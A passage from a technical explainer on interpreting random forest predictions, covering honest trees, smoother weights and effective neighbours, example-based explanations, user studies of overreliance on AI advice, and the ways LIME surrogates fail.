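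Wager and Athey address this by growing honest trees. A tree is honest if it uses each example's label either to place splits or to compute leaf averages, but never both. To build one, the algorithm draws a random subsample without replacement and divides it in half. It chooses the splits using the labels in one half, then fills the leaves with averages of the labels in the other half. Given an example's features, its weight in the tree is independent of its own label.

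This makes statistical inference possible. Wager and Athey proved that, as the training set grows, an honest forest's predictions become normally distributed around the true average outcome. The proof requires that the true average change smoothly with the features, that every feature have some chance of being chosen at each split, that no split be too lopsided, and that the subsamples grow at a restricted rate. Wager and Athey estimate the variance from how the trees' predictions vary with the examples each tree received, not from the sum of squared weights. *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) proves, under a somewhat different honesty condition, that the trees' predictions converge to the true average if the leaf around the query shrinks in a regular way and the number of observations grows fast enough to keep it filled.

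Wager and Athey's forests are still not linear smoothers. They divide the data separately for each tree, so C's label helps choose the splits in some trees and enters the averages in others. If C's label changes and we regrow the forest, the splits it helped choose may move. *Modified Causal Forest* (2022) notes that under this scheme each weight may still depend on many observations.

That paper's own method divides the data once, for the whole forest, so the labels in the averaging half have no effect on any split. If C is in that half and we raise its label by 9, then regrow the forest with the same random draws, the prediction changes by exactly nine times C's weight. Given the other half, this forest is a linear smoother of the averaging half. *Ordered Correlation Forest* (2023) divides its data in the same way, which gives it a simple variance formula. The variance is the number of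 examples in the averaging half times the variance of the product of an example's weight and its outcome.

The weights of such a forest don't fully explain its predictions, though. The half of the training set used to choose the splits has zero weight in every prediction, but changing those examples' labels could move every leaf boundary.

Using fewer labels for each task doesn't necessarily make predictions worse. *Ordered Correlation Forest* compared honest and ordinary versions of its method, which estimates the probabilities of ordered categories, in 12 simulated settings. The honest version had a lower mean squared error in 11 and tied in the other. In the simplest design with 4,000 examples, the error was 0.014 for the honest version and 0.032 for the ordinary one. But *Local Linear Forests* (2018) reports that honesty can improve or worsen predictions, and *Honesty in Causal Forests*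 (2025) recommends treating it as a design choice whose value depends on the noise, the sample size and the tuning, among other things. Honesty also has to be chosen before training. If a bank has already refused a loan using an ordinary forest, the weights of an honest forest grown afterwards explain a different model.

### Effective parameters and effective neighbours

The sum of squared weights is a poor guide to the size of a forest's variance, but it is a useful measure of how widely the forest spreads its weight. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, turned it into a measure of effective parameters that applies to any set of inputs. Their 2024 paper on forests uses the same measure. For n training examples and any set of queries,

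effective parameters = n × the average, over the queries, of (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the result lies between 1 and n. It equals 1 if every training label always has the same weight, and n if each prediction uses only one label. A k-nearest-neighbour method gives k labels a weight of 1/k each, so its squared weights sum to 1/k and it has n/k effective parameters. Dividing n by the effective parameters therefore gives an effective number of neighbours for any such smoother. For a single query, this is

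effective neighbours = 1/(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

In the six-label example, the effective number of neighbours is 1/0.315, or about 3.2. Four labels have nonzero weight, but the weights are uneven, so they are about as concentrated as in an equal average of three labels. The effective number of parameters is 6 × 0.315, or about 1.9.

In the earlier illustration with two training examples and two fully grown trees, the forest has one effective parameter and two effective neighbours between the two splits. Close to either example, it has two effective parameters and one effective neighbour, as a single tree does everywhere.

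Curth and colleagues found the same pattern in the five-feature simulation, using 500 training inputs and 500 new ones. They grew the trees fully, without bootstrapping. At the training inputs, every forest had 500 effective parameters and one effective neighbour, regardless of the number of trees. At new inputs, a single tree also used one neighbour, but the number of effective neighbours rose as they added trees, and rose further when they allowed fewer features at each split.

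When Curth and colleagues limited the number of leaves instead of growing the trees fully, forests still smoothed more at new inputs than at training inputs, but the gap shrank quickly as the trees got shallower. Bootstrapping narrowed the gap by smoothing the predictions at training inputs, but didn't close it. The main patterns also appeared in four real data sets, which covered Miami house prices, superconductors, California house values and the biological response to molecules.

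Smoothing also increases with distance from the training data. Curth and colleagues shifted each feature of a training input by a random amount and found that, without retraining, the forest used a larger effective number of neighbours as the shifts grew. The trees disagree more about which training examples belong with an unfamiliar input, so the forest spreads its weight over more of them. Explaining an unusual case may therefore require listing more training examples than explaining a typical one.

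Degrees of freedom can't show most of this because they measure only how closely the prediction at each training input follows that input's own label, and adding trees doesn't change that. The sum of squared weights also changes when the forest spreads weight differently among the other labels, and we can calculate it for new inputs.

### Explaining a prediction on a training example

These results matter when someone wants to explain a prediction on a training example, such as a lender asking why the model gives a certain score to a past customer in the training set. If the trees are fully grown without bootstrapping, and no other record has the same features, that customer is alone in a leaf of every tree. The customer's own label then gets a weight of one, so the prediction equals that label. This explanation passes the label-change test, but the lender can't use it to learn how the forest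 would treat a similar customer.

With bootstrapping, about 63% of the trees are trained on the customer. If those trees are fully grown, each puts all its weight on the customer's own label, so that label gets about 63% of the forest's total weight. Larger leaves reduce this figure because they also contain other customers.

The out-of-bag prediction avoids the problem by using only trees that didn't train on the customer. Rhodes and colleagues set each example's RF-GAP weight on itself to zero, and the other weights still sum to one. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) uses this property to apply the weights to training points. But these weights explain the out-of-bag prediction, which usually differs from the full forest's output for the same customer. They therefore fail on output agreement if the lender acted on the full forest's score, though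 they are the better choice if the question is what the other records imply about this customer.

### Growing the forest again with another seed

Two forests trained on the same data with the same settings usually have different weights, because the random seed determines the bootstrap samples and the features considered at each split. The seed can matter even when every tree trains on the full dataset and considers every feature at each split, because several splits may fit equally well. Scikit-learn, for example, breaks such ties using a random ordering of the features.

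An experiment by Curth and colleagues comes close to measuring the effect. They trained 50 versions of each model on the same data, changing only the seed, and used the true test outcomes to find the best of the 50. They measured how far the predictions of all 50 were from those of the best one. The differences shrank rapidly as they added trees, and shrank most for the most heavily randomised forests.

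This shows that large forests make stable predictions, but stable predictions don't guarantee stable weights. In the six-label example, a forest that gave B and D a weight of one half each would make the same prediction as the original forest, (12 + 22)/2 = 17, while giving no weight to C, the most important example in the original explanation.

Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much the weights vary. Once the data are fixed, the trees are independent draws from the same random recipe, and each forest weight is an average over those draws. Its standard deviation across seeds therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for T trees. Suppose each leaf holds one example, and a certain training example shares the query's leaf in 5% of all the trees that the recipe could produce. In a forest of 500 trees, its weight has a standard deviation of

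√(0.05 × 0.95/500) ≈ 0.01,

so it will usually be between 4% and 6%. An example with a long-run weight of 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, which is nearly half its weight. Larger leaves make the weights steadier because each tree spreads its weight over several examples.

The ranking of training examples by weight can be less stable than the weights. With single-example leaves and 500 trees, an example with a long-run weight of 4% would outrank one with 5% in about a fifth of forests. With 2,000 trees, this would happen in about 6%. A list of the "top ten" training examples may therefore change with the seed even if the prediction barely moves. Regrowing the forest a few times with different seeds would show how much the list changes.

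Growing more trees reduces this kind of variation, as far as computing time allows. Wager and Athey assume enough trees to make it negligible in their theory, and cite a recommendation to grow about as many trees as there are training examples. But more trees can't remove the variation that comes from the labels. With unlimited trees, the weights would settle on fixed values for this training set, but new labels could still change them.

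## What do the weights tell a reader about one prediction?

To explain a prediction with its weights, an analyst can list the training examples from the heaviest down, with the features and label of each. Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, print such a list for a forest that predicts annual salaries from a German household survey. The query is a 47-year-old man who lives alone and works full-time in finance. The forest predicts a 2019 salary of €84,705, and he reported €83,279. In all, 171 survey records from earlier years have some weight, and the heaviest five have 47% of it:

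| Survey year | Age | Years of education | Salary (€) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 45 | 14.5 | 94,903 | 14.4% |
| 2018 | 45 | 18 | 79,206 | 11.6% |
| 2017 | 44 | 15 | 100,433 | 8.1% |
| 2016 | 44 | 14.5 | 51,608 | 7.5% |
| 2015 | 43 | 14.5 | 87,173 | 5.5% |

All five records describe men who live alone and work full-time in finance. The first, fourth and fifth are the man's own answers from earlier years, so more than a quarter of the weight is on his past salaries. Scores for age, education and industry wouldn't have revealed that. This overlap matters if you want to know how well the forest predicts the salaries of people who aren't in its training data, and Koster and Krüger suggest keeping one record per person if that is a concern.

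The labels also show how uncertain the prediction is. These records are among the most similar to the query, yet their salaries differ by almost €50,000. The man's own salary rose from €51,608 to €94,903 in one year.

It is harder to tell from the weights whether the query lies in a sparse region, where the forest has little relevant data, because the weights sum to one however unusual the query is. In the one-split tree, a query of 50 gets the same weights as a query of 1.5. An analyst can detect the problem by comparing the query's features with those of the training examples. If the nearest examples to a query of 50 are at 1 and 2, the tree is extrapolating.

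### Predicting when the forest will be wrong

*Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2023) uses the weights to judge when a prediction is likely to be far off. Its forest estimates the prices of US corporate bonds. Many of these bonds trade less than once a day, so there is often no recent price. The label was the percentage difference between a trade's price and an estimate of the previous day's closing bid. One of the 18 features was a rough estimate of that difference, based on trades and quotes, and the other 17 described the bond and the market. The training trades came from the nine months to April 2023 and the test trades from the next three months. The forest's root mean squared error was 0.356, 9% lower than the rough estimate's 0.392.

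For 50 random test trades, Rosaler and colleagues sorted the training trades by RF-GAP weight, which for a new query is the ordinary smoother weight. On average, they needed about 500 of the 7,500 training trades to closely approximate the forest's prediction, which is more than anyone would read to understand one price. That is about 7% of the training set, although *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* quotes the share as 15%.

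A summary of the neighbours can still be useful. Rosaler and colleagues scored each test trade by averaging the forest's absolute errors on the training trades, using the test trade's weights. Average prediction error rose steadily with this score across the test set. For example, the score was 36.67 for one badly predicted trade and 7.23 for a well-predicted one, compared with an average error of 18.27 over the whole training set. (The units are probably hundredths of a percentage point, judging by the overall test error.) The study doesn't compare the score with simpler warnings, such as how much the trees disagree. The score also relies on training errors, which tend to be too low because a training example's own label usually contributes to its prediction.

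For the badly predicted trade, the neighbours with the largest weights were at the edge of the data, where trades were sparse. Rosaler and colleagues found this by plotting the neighbours on the two features with the largest SHAP scores. They needed a feature attribution to know which two of the 18 features to plot.

They also trained a classifier to predict whether the next trade would be above or below the previous closing price, and it was right 81% of the time. Here they tried two warning signs. The first was the share of weight on the predicted class, which was 0.62 in a wrong prediction and 0.98 in a correct one. For an averaging classifier this is just the forest's own predicted probability, so computing the weights adds nothing. The second was an outlier score for each class, based on

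number of training examples in the class / sum of the squared weights on them.

A class's score is high if the class has little weight or its weight is thinly spread. The classifier did better when the score was much higher for the class it rejected than for the class it predicted.

The number of neighbours is a less dependable sign of error. Two trades dominated the wrong prediction and many contributed to the correct one, but Curth and colleagues found that forests spread their weight over more examples as inputs moved away from the training data. A prediction with many neighbours may therefore also be unreliable.

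### Error margins from the neighbours

*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* avoids this problem by using out-of-bag errors instead of training errors. Its method, RF-FIRE, produces a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true label a stated share of the time. For a 90% interval, it takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the neighbours' errors and adds each to the prediction. If the forest predicts 17 and those percentiles are −3 and 5, the interval runs from 14 to 22.

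The user must choose how many neighbours to include. With the whole training set, every query gets an interval of the same width. With fewer neighbours, the intervals are narrower on average and vary in width from query to query, but they may miss the true label too often. In tests on 35 regression data sets, about 200 neighbours, or 3% of the average data set, were generally enough to reach the intended coverage, and the intervals were typically narrower than with the whole set.

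The tests also compared RF-FIRE with whole-set intervals and with Meinshausen's quantile forests, using a score that combines width and coverage:

score = 1/[width × (1 + |actual coverage − intended coverage|)].

RF-FIRE scored 1.97 on average, whole-set intervals 1.85 and quantile forests 1.76. This is weak evidence that RF-FIRE's intervals are better, because the score penalises missed coverage lightly. If the intended coverage is 95%, an interval of width 1 that achieves it scores 1. An interval of width 0.9 that covers only 85% of cases scores higher, at 1/(0.9 × 1.1) = 1.01, although it misses three times as often.

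For classification, the same work weights each neighbour by whether the forest classified it correctly out of bag, which gives an estimate of the chance that the new prediction is right. If this trust score is useful, accuracy should rise as the least trusted cases are removed. The weights offered little improvement over simpler or older scores. Over 72 data sets, the area under the resulting accuracy curve averaged 0.932, against 0.929 for the gap between the forest's top two class probabilities. A second version, which compares the largest weights on one class with the largest on all the others, reached 0.965, against 0.964 for an older proximity method.

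### Exact lists and short lists

The complete list of weights is exact but usually too long to read. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, measured its length on 4,200 chemical compounds, with a label describing how each divides between octanol and water. Increasing the number of trees from 100 to 1,500 raised the average number of training compounds with some weight in a prediction from 54 to 322, while the root mean squared error fell only from 0.852 to 0.844. Growing more trees also makes the weights vary less from one random seed to another. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 30 lengthened the list from 54 compounds to 978 and increased the error from 0.849 to 0.992.

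The list of training examples with weight can be much longer for classification. When Boström reduced the same label to above or below average, about 566 compounds had weight, because the leaves held more examples. In a forest trained on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, an average of 5,847 images had weight.

Boström's remedy changes the prediction. It keeps only the k largest weights, rescales them to sum to one, and predicts with those. Koster and Krüger tested the same idea on 18 regression data sets, with forests of 1,000 trees. The table shows the loss in accuracy, and its last column gives the median change in squared error relative to the full forest.

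| Examples kept | Compounds: error (Boström) | MNIST: accuracy (Boström) | 18 data sets: change in squared error (Koster and Krüger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.850 | 92.2% | +22% |
| 5 | 0.822 | 95.2% | +12% |
| 10 | 0.803 | 97.4% | +2% |
| 20 | 0.793 | 98.2% | −2% |
| 50 | 0.788 | 98.4% | −5% |
| All | 0.796 | 97.2% | 0 |

Very short lists reduce accuracy, but lists of 20 or more examples often beat the full forest. Koster and Krüger explain this with a simplified model of the weights. In that model, dropping the many small weights removes noise if the forest estimates them badly and the largest ones well, but it loses information if the small weights are accurate. Results vary widely around the medians. Keeping three examples raised the squared error by 61% on one data set and lowered it by 31% on another. The median increase from keeping three was 32% with settings tuned for the full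 forest and 13% with settings tuned for the short list.

A short list of the training examples with the most weight exactly explains a prediction made from those examples alone, so it is a sound explanation if people act on that prediction instead of the full forest's. It explains the full forest's prediction less completely, because it can leave out most of the weight. In MNIST, the top ten images classify digits as accurately as the whole forest does, but they have less than 5% of the weight. The top five examples had between 2% of the weight (in data on Zurich transport delays) and 50% (in data on superconductors).

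Rescaling also distorts the label-change test. In the salary example, dropping the other 166 records and rescaling raises the heaviest record's weight from 14.4% to 30.6%. If that record's salary had been €10,000 higher and the trees had stayed the same, the full forest's prediction would have risen by about €1,440, but the rescaled weight implies a rise of €3,060.

An analyst can avoid both problems by keeping the original weights and adding one line for the remaining records. The five records average €84,184 with 47% of the weight, so the other 166 must average about €85,170 with 53%. Together they give the forest's €84,705. This is nearly as short as the truncated list, and it shows how much of the prediction comes from records the reader hasn't seen.

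### What the list leaves out

Koster and Krüger infer that gender, family status and industry are highly relevant to the forest's prediction, because all five records match the query on these features. The inference is reasonable, but three of the records describe the same man and would match him on any stable characteristic, even one the forest never used. More generally, an example can share many leaves with the query because of a few features and resemble it in the others by coincidence or correlation.

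The man also can't tell from the list whether another year of education would raise his predicted salary. The record with 18 years of education has a lower salary than the one above it, but the two men may differ in other ways that affected the splits. To find out, an analyst has to add a year of education to the input and run it through the forest again, or go beyond the weights, for example by using them to fit local slopes.

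In *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024), Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues try to fill this gap with other training examples, which they choose using RF-GAP. A counterfactual is the closest example with a different label, and suggests what would have to change for a refused applicant to be approved. A semi-factual is the most distant example with the same label, and suggests what could change without affecting the outcome. They also select prototypes, which represent a class well, and critics, which the prototypes represent badly.

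A counterfactual chosen in this way is a real case, unlike an artificial input, but it may differ from the query in several features, and the method doesn't identify which ones matter. The forest's prediction for it may also differ from its recorded label, in which case it isn't an example of an input that changes the output. Semi-factuals have a further problem, because Yampolsky and colleagues define distance as one minus proximity, which makes all the examples that never share a leaf with the query equally distant. In a forest with deep trees, that is most of the training set, and the definition gives no basis for choosing which of them to show.

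### Do people understand examples better than feature scores?

Examples seem to help people predict what a model will do. In *Tree Space Prototypes*, Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020) asked people recruited online to guess whether a model made of many trees would classify cars as fuel-efficient. One group saw prototypes of each class, and the other saw plots of Shapley values, the feature scores behind SHAP. Among the 42 people who passed the attention checks, the prototype group guessed correctly 79% of the time and the Shapley group 72%. The p-value was 0.035 in a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The two groups were about equally confident.

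Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (*Won't you see my neighbor?*, 2022) found a similar benefit for a neural network that classifies images. Participants were better at predicting whether the network would label an image correctly when they had information about the image's nearest neighbours in the network's internal features. The neighbours also seemed to influence what participants themselves thought the image showed.

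Studies of decisions made with AI advice are less encouraging. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications, most of them with advice from a random forest. Some saw only the advice, its confidence and the forest's accuracy, while others also saw an explanation, such as three similar applications or SHAP scores. To see whether people would follow bad advice, Cau and Spano chose eight test cases of which the forest got only five right, well below its usual 83%. SHAP scores didn't significantly improve decisions by the study's strict threshold. Eleven people called the similar applications easy and quick to use, and another 11 said they lacked detail or were hard to trust.

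Their distrust was reasonable, because Cau and Spano chose the applications by straight-line distance between standardised features, so some of them may have had no weight in the forest's prediction. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) also chose neighbours by straight-line distance in at least one of its tasks, and compared them with LIME scores. According to Cau and Spano's summary of its income-prediction results, examples improved accuracy compared with no assistance when the AI was right, while feature scores tended to increase overreliance when it was wrong.

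Other experiments found that examples increase overreliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a randomised experiment, found that neither examples nor feature scores made people rely on the AI more appropriately than advice alone did. Examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them followed wrong advice more often. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that both examples and rules tend to increase overreliance.

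A list of a forest's heaviest training examples might do better than neighbours chosen by straight-line distance, since it shows records the forest used. It might also be more persuasive when the forest is wrong. Tan and colleagues' prototypes came from the trees, but they represented whole classes and weren't the neighbours behind each prediction. Boström left to future research whether weighted examples are useful in practical tasks.

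## How does LIME fit a local surrogate, and where does the fit fail?

LIME estimates how a prediction would respond to a change in the input, which a list of training examples doesn't show. It runs thousands of altered inputs through the model and fits a linear surrogate to the outputs. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way for a forest as for any other model. But a forest's output changes in steps, so the best-fitting line depends heavily on which altered inputs LIME uses.

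### From samples to coefficients

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the model to explain, L is the surrogate's error near the query, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The error is

L = the sum, over the sampled inputs z, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z′ is a simplified version of z, and the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the query. For a classifier, f is the probability of one class. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K nonzero coefficients. They pick the K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients of those features by weighted least squares. Using 5,000 samples, they explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop.

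Their paper works with text and images. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the public software does by default with a table of numerical features:

1. Divide each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Create 5,000 artificial inputs. For each feature of each input, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges.
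3. Run the artificial inputs through the model and record its outputs.
4. Replace each feature value with 1 if it is in the same bin as the query's value, and with 0 if it isn't.
5. Give each input the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the query's and ν is the kernel width.
6. Fit a linear model to the 0s and 1s by weighted ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly, and report the largest ones.

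A user then sees output such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000: +0.12". An optional selection step before the final step keeps the model sparse.

The samples cover the whole range of the training data, so only the weights make the fit local, and the default weights favor nearby samples only mildly. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) gives the default width as 0.75√d for d features, while Garreau and von Luxburg give the slightly larger √(0.75d). With the first width, an input that shares no bin with the query has a weight of exp(−1/1.125) = 0.41, however many features there are, while an input that shares every bin has a weight of 1. With ten features, only about one sample in a million shares every bin, so a run of 5,000 samples will rarely include one.

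Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, given enough samples, the coefficients settle on fixed values, and derived a formula for them. For each feature, it amounts to

coefficient = weighted average output when the feature is in the query's bin − weighted average output when it is in any other bin.

LIME gives a feature that the model never uses a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. A forest's LIME coefficients are the averages of its trees' coefficients, just as its smoother weights are the averages of its trees' weights. But two queries that fall in the same bins get the same explanation. If the forest's predictions for them differ, the surrogate can't match both.

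In the one-split tree, the training inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 have quartiles at −1.25, 0 and 1.25. The query of 0.5 is in the bin from 0 to 1.25, where the tree always outputs 1. In the other three bins it outputs 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. This is correct as a comparison of bins, but when the input moves from 0.5 to 1.5, it leaves the bin and the surrogate's output falls to 0.33, while the tree's stays at 1.

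### The slope of a step

The role of the neighbourhood is easier to see without bins. Suppose we draw many inputs from a normal distribution centred on the query, 0.5, with standard deviation s, and fit an ordinary least-squares line to the tree's outputs. Sampling near the query takes the place of the distance weights. The slope of the line is the covariance of inputs and outputs divided by the variance of the inputs. The tree outputs 1 above 0 and 0 below it, so the covariance is sφ(0.5/s), where φ is the standard normal density, and the variance is s². Therefore

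slope = φ(0.5/s)/s.

The table also gives the line's value at the query (where the tree outputs 1) and its R², the share of the variation in the tree's outputs that the line accounts for.

| Spread s | Slope | Line's value at the query | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The tree's true slope at the query is 0. Only the narrowest neighbourhood recovers this slope, because practically none of its samples cross the split, but the fitted line doesn't show that the tree's prediction drops to 0 half a unit away. The fitted slope is steepest when s equals the distance to the split. At that width, the line implies that raising the input by half a unit would raise the output by 0.24, but the tree's output wouldn't change. Lowering the input by slightly more than half a unit would cut the tree's output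 by 1, but the line's by only about 0.24.

R² rises steadily as the neighbourhood widens, while the line's value at the query becomes less accurate, so R² doesn't help in choosing a width here.

A forest's prediction has many more steps than this tree's, and most of them are smaller, but it is still flat between splits, so every slope is zero in a narrow enough neighbourhood. In a wider neighbourhood, a slope summarises the steps the samples cross and describes the trend only over that range. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear near the query. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the samples and showing it to the user.

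### Choosing the neighbourhood

Laugel and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a random forest trained to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They used LIME to explain three predictions in different parts of the plot, and drew the class boundary implied by each surrogate. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points. In each case LIME had roughly recovered the overall boundary. The surrogates also agreed less with the forest in small circles around each point than in large ones. A LIME explanation can therefore miss features that matter only near the query because it picks up those that matter everywhere.

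The binned version can also give a nonzero coefficient to a feature that has no effect near the query. Suppose a tree uses two features, and LIME's bins divide the data into a grid of four columns and four rows. The tree outputs 1 in one cell and 0 in the other 15. At the default width, a query in that cell gets a coefficient of 0.34 for the column feature. A query three rows away in the same column still gets 0.22, because some of the samples in that column fall in the cell where the tree outputs 1. But the tree outputs 0 everywhere in this query's row, so changing the column feature alone cannot change the output. Garreau and von Luxburg found this pattern in a fitted regression tree and showed that the same formula applies to forests. They expect the pattern to be less visible with many features, because such alignments are rarer.

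### Sampling noise

LIME draws its inputs at random, so a second run on the same prediction gives somewhat different coefficients. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this on a forest of 200 trees that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. With 5,000 samples per run, the feature rankings from two runs had a median correlation of 0.944, and the top three features were usually the same. The rankings are stable enough for a short list of important features, but the scores are less reliable for comparing how much each feature matters.

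More samples reduce this noise but require more calls to the model. The noise shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. Narrow neighbourhoods need far more, because only a few of the samples carry much weight. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that their guarantee is hard to use for widths below 1 with more than ten features. An analyst who narrows the kernel to get a more local explanation therefore usually gets a noisier one too. The errors in the slope table would remain even with unlimited samples, because they were calculated under that assumption.

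### Off-distribution inputs

A forest returns an output for any input, even an impossible one, and LIME fits its surrogate to all of these outputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, November 2026) tested how often artificial inputs break basic rules, using five numerical features from the same census records. These included capital gains and capital losses, neither of which can be negative. Adding normally distributed noise to real records produced an impossible input 73% of the time. Most people have no capital gains or losses, and noise around zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two values becomes negative in three out of four such cases.

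LIME's own sampler did much better on a different set of six features: age, weekly hours and four categories such as occupation. Only 0.2% of the inputs it generated were impossible. But an anomaly detector flagged 36% of all the generated inputs as unlike the data, compared with 10% of real records it hadn't seen. How often LIME generates inputs unlike the data therefore depends a good deal on the features.

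Burger also compared surrogates fitted to LIME's samples with surrogates fitted to real records near the query, for 250 predictions of a 100-tree forest. On held-out nearby records, the mean squared difference between surrogate and forest was 0.017 with LIME's samples and 0.006 with real records. At the query itself, the surrogates missed the forest's predicted probability by an average of 0.09 and 0.04, respectively. LIME's samples also covered a wider area, so unrealistic inputs may not be the main cause of the difference.

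### Correlated features

LIME draws each feature independently, so it can combine ordinary values in ways that never occur in real data. Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice. One tree splits at 0 on the first copy, and another tree splits at 0 on the second. For any real input the trees agree, and their average is 0 or 1. If each copy is above 0 half the time, half of LIME's samples have one copy above 0 and the other below, and the forest outputs 0.5 for them. LIME gives the two copies equal coefficients. This correctly describes what the forest would do if one copy changed without the other, but in real data they always change together.

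Real data can come close to this. In Burger's test on breast-cancer measurements, the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei had a correlation of about 0.998. Independent noise put 66% of the artificial inputs in sparse regions, and noise that preserved the correlation put 12% there. For radius and texture, with a correlation of about 0.31, both kinds of noise put about 7% in sparse regions. But preserving correlations doesn't prevent impossible values. In the census test with five numerical features, it left the share of impossible inputs at 73%.

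Breaking the correlations between features can also change an explanation without making the surrogate fit noticeably worse. For the 100-tree forest, Burger drew samples from the 150 real records nearest to the query, then shuffled each feature separately to break those correlations. The top-ranked feature changed in 20% of cases, compared with 8% when the samples were redrawn without shuffling. The squared gap on test records was almost the same, at 0.0066 with shuffling and 0.0064 without. This was a mild test because shuffling such similar records created few unusual inputs. The detector flagged 4.8% of the shuffled samples and 4.2% of the originals.

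### Coefficients that vanish

Some kernel widths can remove an important feature from LIME's explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed this in *Explaining the Explainer* for a simplified LIME, which weights samples by their straight-line distance from the query. They explained the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, adding eight features that had no effect on its output. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the two active features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient fell to about zero while the first did not. They also proved that the surrogate's prediction at the query is generally wrong, even though the model is linear.

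Garreau and von Luxburg found that, in the default software, the kernel width has no effect on LIME's coefficients for a linear model, but the number of bins can make them zero. If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the query is just above 0, five bins put the query in the middle one, whose average is 0. The other four also average 0, so the coefficient is zero however strongly the model depends on the feature. With the default four bins, the query's bin averages 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the model's slope. A query just below 0 would get −3.33 times the slope from the same model. The sign shows whether the query's bin raises the output relative to the other bins, so a user who reads it as the direction of the feature's effect will sometimes be wrong.

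The width matters again for other models. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a non-linear model of wine quality, every coefficient vanished at very small widths, where the weights are so small that the ridge penalty dominates the fit. One coefficient changed sign as the width grew. They therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. Laugel and colleagues object that the same default isn't local enough. Both positions are reasonable, because a wide kernel gives a stable explanation of a larger region than the user asked about, and narrowing it can make the explanation unstable.

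### Fidelity depends on where it is measured

The usual check on a surrogate is how closely it matches the model on a set of inputs. In another experiment, Burger showed that a surrogate can score well on this check and still match the model poorly near the query. The model was a small neural network trained on 2,000 half-moon points. Burger picked 50 queries where the network was almost undecided between the classes, fitted a separate logistic surrogate around each one using 3,000 normally distributed samples, and tested each surrogate on another 4,500 samples.

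| Distance from the query | Share of test samples | Squared gap | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The last column is what Burger calls target-model skill:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared gap / squared gap of a constant prediction).

A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant equal to the network's average output over the samples used for fitting. Near the query, the surrogates were only modestly better than the constant, but fewer than one in twenty test samples came from there, so the overall score was 0.74. At the queries themselves, they were off by 0.19 on average.

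These queries were hard cases because Burger chose them from the network's decision boundary, and the surrogates weren't LIME's. But any overall fidelity score is an average of regional scores, weighted by how many samples fall in each region, and when there are many dimensions, very few samples fall near the query. Reports should therefore state the region that a fidelity score covers.

### Scores that move while R² stays the same

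Patel's main experiment shows that LIME's explanations can change even when their fidelity score doesn't. Patel kept the trained 200-tree forest unchanged but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the forest. The six binning schemes used three, five or ten bins, with edges either equally spaced or at quantiles of the data. LIME explained the same 120 predictions under each scheme, with its own binning switched off to avoid interference.

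Rounding ages into three equally spaced bins changed them by an average of 6.4 years. LIME's coefficient for age changed by a median of 0.0073, about three times as much as between two runs on the original data. The median R² went from 0.545 to 0.544, and it stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 across all six schemes. Age is only one of 12 features, which is probably why its coefficient can change without much effect on the overall fit.

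The change in the coefficient isn't necessarily an error, because the forest received different inputs and its response to a person's true age really had changed. But someone who monitored only R² would have missed it. In four of the six schemes, the change in LIME's coefficient was no larger than its run-to-run noise, so a user comparing two single runs couldn't have detected it either. SHAP's scores for age changed by more than their own noise in all six. Patel notes that this may follow partly from SHAP's definition, because SHAP values have to add up to the prediction's difference from the average, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb a shift in the output.

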